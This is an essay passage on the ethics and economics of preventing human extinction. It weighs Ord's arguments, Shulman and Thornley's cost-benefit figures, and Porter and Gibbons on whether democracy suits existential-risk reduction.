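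Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous epidemic begins, a 10% chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that a global catastrophe kills everybody. The chance of extinction is then one in 10,000. Halving any one of the three figures reduces it to one in 20,000, so, as *Defense in depth* points out, cutting 1% to 0.5% helps as much as cutting 10% to 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers of defence. They also discuss "structural conditions" that weaken these defences but do not themselves threaten to kill everyone.

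Poverty, corruption and distrust of doctors could all be conditions of this kind. A distrustful population is less likely to report the first cases or accept a vaccine, which would raise the first two figures in the example. So the field's framework can represent social causes, and researchers who leave them out do so by choice. But researchers can't use this model or the disaster researchers' formula to find those causes, because each begins with a number for the hazard. To learn why nine states keep nuclear weapons, for example, they have to study those states.

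But resilience in this model is not quite the opposite of vulnerability in disaster research. A well-stocked refuge on a remote island could halve the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. In the example, this would reduce the risk of extinction exactly as much as halving the chance that the epidemic begins. But better prevention would also cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, while the refuge would leave it at 1% and do nothing for the billions of people living elsewhere.

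This difference comes from what the model counts, so adding more social causes wouldn't remove it. The people outside the refuge affect the model's result only if their survival affects whether humanity dies out. A researcher who thinks their deaths matter in themselves has to count those deaths separately and decide how to weigh them against the risk of extinction.

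## Can the case for preventing extinction do without the disputed assumptions?

Existential risk research can be defended by starting from those deaths and leaving out the far future. Almost everyone has some reason to avoid a catastrophe that could kill us all, whatever they think of transhumanism or technological maturity. In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), a forum contributor called technicalities imagines someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. This person might visit galleries or give money to artists, but should also care about how the world might end, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy art. The writer was 70% confident in this argument and listed people who can ignore it.

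Torres sorts views about human extinction into three groups. People with an "equivalence" view think extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance because billions of people die in pain. People with a "further-loss" view think the end of humanity is a loss in addition to any such harm. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if humans no longer existed, though even they can object to a nuclear war.

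The three groups can therefore agree about most of the disasters that researchers study. They disagree about a case that Ord mentions, in which everybody decides not to have children and humanity dies out without anyone suffering or dying early. This case helps show what each argument for survival assumes.

### Ord's five grounds

Ord makes the broad defence at length in the second chapter of *The Precipice*. His reasons for preventing existential catastrophe concern present people, future people, the past, humanity's character and its place in the universe. He is most confident in those about the present and the future.

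The argument from present people does not depend on a theory of humanity. A nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would cause more than seven billion early deaths, and each victim matters as a person. But this argument gives us no reason to object to extinction that happens because no more children are born.

Ord's argument from the future depends on the disputed assumptions, because it counts the generations that would never live. He compares distance in time with distance in space. He would worry as much if his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya as if she fell ill at home in Oxford, and he thinks that people who live thousands of years from now matter as much as we do. The comparison is persuasive about people who will exist, but it less clearly covers people who will exist only if we decide to have descendants, since his wife is a real person wherever she is.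 Anyone who uses this argument also has to say which successors count.

Ord's argument from the past borrows Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. When Ord's daughter was born, he thanked his parents and apologised that he could never repay them. They told him that people pass such things on to their children instead. Humanity's ancestors likewise left work for later generations to finish, and we would fail them if we let humanity end with us.

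He adds that only a surviving humanity can make amends for the past, for example by restoring ecosystems or answering for persecution, stolen land and genocide. This makes the history that Whyte describes a reason to prevent extinction. Making amends also requires more than the survival of intelligent life or of a space colony of billionaires. The descendants of those who took the land owe something to the descendants of those who lost it, so both peoples have to survive and remember what happened.

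The argument from character depends most heavily on a theory of humanity. Ord compares our species to an adolescent who takes risks without thinking about the decades ahead, and accuses it of lacking prudence and patience. This can be literally true only if humanity across all generations is a single agent. Finneron-Burns observes that "humanity" often seems to mean "some corporate entity", independent of the people who belong to it. But humanity has no equivalent of a company's directors, who can decide to be more careful. If two governments build missiles while most of the world objects, it is odd to blame humanity for imprudence. Ord allows that talk of humanity's virtues may be only a convenient way to diagnose its weaknesses. He also accepts that looking at how power and responsibility divide people is sometimes more important.

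His last argument is that we may be the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong or understand the laws of nature. If so, our extinction would end all moral action. But nobody knows whether we are the only ones. The argument also depends on these abilities rather than on our species, so machines that could reason about right and wrong would do just as well.

Ord thinks the conclusion is more secure because people can reach it from so many moral traditions. He is right if the conclusion is only that we should try to stop a disaster that would kill everyone. But these traditions lead to different answers about how much to spend and whether a peaceful replacement by machines would matter.

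### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to answer the title's question without appealing to the far future. They are sympathetic to longtermism, but think the usual argument from future lives "overshoots". If losing those lives would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate for long. So they turn to cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to assess rules on road safety and pollution.

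They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety.

| Step in the calculation | Amount |
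|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Average number of American lives saved | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | Less than $400 billion |

An American's risk falls by 0.055 percentage points because a global catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. The value of a life comes from studies of what people will pay, or what extra wages they will accept, for small changes in their own risk of dying. Seven million dollars is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest of the standard discount rates. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already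 alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. At that reduction, with the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgement, and on the cautious assumptions the package is not worth its cost if the reduction is below about 0.06 points. To show that there is enough risk to reduce, they combine Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade.

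But Ord's figures for artificial intelligence and pandemics estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes futures where most people survive but humanity loses its potential. Shulman and Thornley count all of this as risk of a disaster that kills five billion. Their calculation therefore relies on the disputed concept it was meant to avoid. If a sceptic leaves out artificial intelligence, the risk falls to about 0.8% per decade. The package would then have to eliminate an eighth of the risk instead of an eighteenth to achieve the same absolute reduction, which is harder but not absurd.

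A footnote contains a sturdier argument, which doesn't require belief in an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another pandemic as bad by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

### Where the calculation stops

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't justify everything that longtermists want. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges, which fail the test because they would save hardly any of the people now alive. They suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists may try to persuade people to give more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should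 commit to not lobbying for spending beyond what citizens are willing to pay.

They also claim that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. One of their reasons is that precautions make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. If a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same research cuts the total risk only from 0.5% to 0.25%. This shows that extra spending achieves less and less, but it doesn't show how much risk would remain once the cheap measures ran out, and a strong longtermist might find that remaining risk intolerable.

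Ord denies that longtermists have to demand too much of people alive today. Most people think that foreigners matter as much as their neighbours without concluding that a government may ruin its own citizens to help them, and he thinks there can be similar limits on what we owe the future. He suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting humanity's potential. For the United States, that would be roughly seven times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, but hardly ruinous. As Shulman and Thornley replied, arguments with such limits don't tell a government how much risk a measure has to remove for each billion dollars it costs, and their own method has the advantage of doing so.

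The method has a political assumption of its own, because how much people will pay to reduce a risk depends on how much money they have. In a country with as many people as the United States but a value of $200,000 per life, the same reduction in risk would be worth about $18 billion instead of $646 billion, even though the people there would be in just as much danger. Shulman and Thornley agree that saving foreigners is morally important and mention it as a further reason to act, but they leave foreigners out of their main calculation.

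### What is lost besides the lives

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them. Philosophers have explained why that matters in ways that don't depend on a vast future population.

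In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world where everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but nobody is born. He thinks many people in either case would lose confidence in what they were doing. It would seem pointless to begin a long search for a cure for cancer, and perhaps to write a book or keep up a tradition. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value now depends on our belief that others will live after us, even though we will never meet them.

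This is a conjecture about how people would feel, and it probably holds better for cancer research than for playing the piano. It also supports only a limited concern for the future. Hardly anyone gives up a project because the Sun will die, so we seem to rely on humanity surviving for several more generations rather than a billion more years.

In Scheffler's account, humanity is a succession of people who take over one another's work, which leaves a good deal of room for history and politics. Arendt had made a similar observation about political argument. Scheffler's account also helps explain why the destruction of a single people is so terrible for its last members. The last speaker of a language has no one to leave it to, even though billions of other people will live on, and extinction would leave everyone without successors in the same way.

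*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) argues that humanity should survive because it is valuable for its own sake, rather than to maximise the number of happy lives. On this view, extinction through childlessness would be a serious loss, but a future with a billion people in each generation need not be worse than one with a trillion.

Frick needs a richer concept of humanity than Scheffler does, because he has to say what makes humanity worth preserving. His concept includes a sense of history, so a population that only reproduced would not qualify. It is less specific about politics. A small colony of rich survivors with a library would preserve humanity in his sense, and someone who objected to how they came to be the survivors would need a separate argument.

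Finneron-Burns explains what would make extinction wrong without using a concept of humanity. As a contractualist, she judges an act by whether people could justify it to everyone it affects, and objections must come from particular people on their own behalf. She considers four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of births, that it would end rational life and civilisation, that it would bring pain or death to living people, and that it would traumatise them. Only the last two could come from people who exist. So a war that killed everybody would be wrong because of what it did to them, but extinction through childlessness would not be wrong if everybody had freely chosen it and nobody suffered.

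Her account is the most political of the three because it depends entirely on what people can justify to one another. It takes less account of history, since the dead and the unborn have no say. But if Scheffler is right about how much we rely on having successors, the harm to the last generation could be much greater than the word "trauma" suggests, and a few people who chose extinction for everyone would have a lot to justify to the others.

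Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that people who are never born have no claim to exist and aren't harmed by not existing. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If people who are never born do have claims, the defence must again count the enormous number of possible future people, which leads back to the conclusion that the interests of living people hardly count.

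### Potential and priority

The modest case doesn't require anyone to become posthuman or settle another galaxy, so it avoids the objections to transhumanism. It also avoids most of the comparison with religious prophecy, because it promises no glorious ending. At least in the versions that count living people first, it avoids Højme's complaint that they are neglected. Hecker himself regards the wish to survive as common sense.

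Because the modest case avoids the disputed assumptions, it does not cover everything the field calls an existential catastrophe. In a contented but stagnant world, nobody dies early, each generation has heirs, and humanity as Frick describes it goes on, so these arguments give us no reason to prevent such a future. In the table above, a permanent tyranny counts as a harm only if it kills people. One could add the misery of living under it, and most people would, but that means deciding how bad a form of government is, which a death toll does not measure.

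The modest case also changes the order of priorities. Ord estimates that a full-scale nuclear war this century is half as likely as an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. But he puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for artificial intelligence. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a longtermist government to move money from nuclear dangers to artificial intelligence and pandemics, whereas they expect a government that counted deaths to worry more about nuclear war.

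The modest case also doesn't put extinction above all other harms. Shulman and Thornley's package would save an average of five million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. With the reduction in risk they find more realistic, the cost is $16,000 per life. The charity evaluator GiveWell has often put the cost of saving a life from malaria at around $5,000. A donor who cares only about present lives, and counts them all equally, would therefore fund malaria programmes first. The package could still be worth funding, because those programmes couldn't usefully absorb $400 billion.

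Other criticisms still apply because they don't depend on the size of the future. A government can drive people like the Benet off their land to save eight billion lives as easily as to save 10¹⁶. Shulman and Thornley's calculation can show that safer missiles are well worth their cost, but it doesn't explain why the missiles exist or who wants to keep them.

### Is democracy only a means?

Whatever reason people have for preventing extinction, they still have to choose how to do it. Some defenders have begun to use political philosophy to make that choice. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is stronger for the design of institutions than for individual action.

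Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that the risk of extinction may undermine John Rawls's case for democracy. Rawls imagined a meeting, the "original position", at which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. They must choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed, and Rawls thought they would insist on democracy, with an equal vote for everyone. Porter and Gibbons reply that nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made extinction more likely, and that democracy might have that effect.

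Porter and Gibbons give three reasons for doubt. Voters know little about politics because a single vote rarely makes learning about it worth the effort. They also have little incentive to think rationally about it, and may lose friends if they change their minds. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters can see now to protection against a disaster that may be centuries away. Porter and Gibbons therefore recommend "political experimentalism", which would allow some undemocratic systems to find out what works best.

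They claim only that nobody knows whether democracy always minimises existential risk, not that it fails to. They also accept that other considerations, such as the self-respect that comes with an equal vote, might justify requiring democracy. When someone objects that today's democracies do better than today's dictatorships, they answer that democracy may not be the reason, and that an undemocratic system nobody has tried might do better still.

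They define existential risk as a risk of permanently destroying humanity's ability to exercise two moral powers that Rawls describes, a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life. This definition covers both extinction and permanent oppression. It does not depend on technological maturity, so a contented, stagnant society whose members could still argue about justice would not count as a catastrophe. Political theory can therefore give the field a concept of what to protect, as Hecker hoped.

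The argument about democracy is weaker. Porter and Gibbons compare the people in the original position to a man who has to bet on several horse races and sees that one of the horses has three legs in casts. Other horses may be in worse shape, but he has some reason to doubt that this one will win every race. The man can lose only his stake, but a country that gives up elections may be unable to get them back, because the people who benefit from the experiment will decide whether it has failed. If that happened in a state powerful enough to dominate the others, it could lead to the permanent oppression that Porter and Gibbons count as an existential catastrophe.

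It is also unclear what the experiment would measure. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system copes best, so they propose to judge systems by how well informed, rational and far-sighted their decisions are. A council of experts might do well by all three measures for decades and still start a nuclear war. Its citizens would have given up their votes without anyone being able to confirm that doing so had reduced the risk.

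The same question arises for someone who accepts only the modest case. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A government could ask its citizens how much of that risk they would accept to keep the right to vote. But citizens who can't vote have no reliable way to make the government act on their answer.
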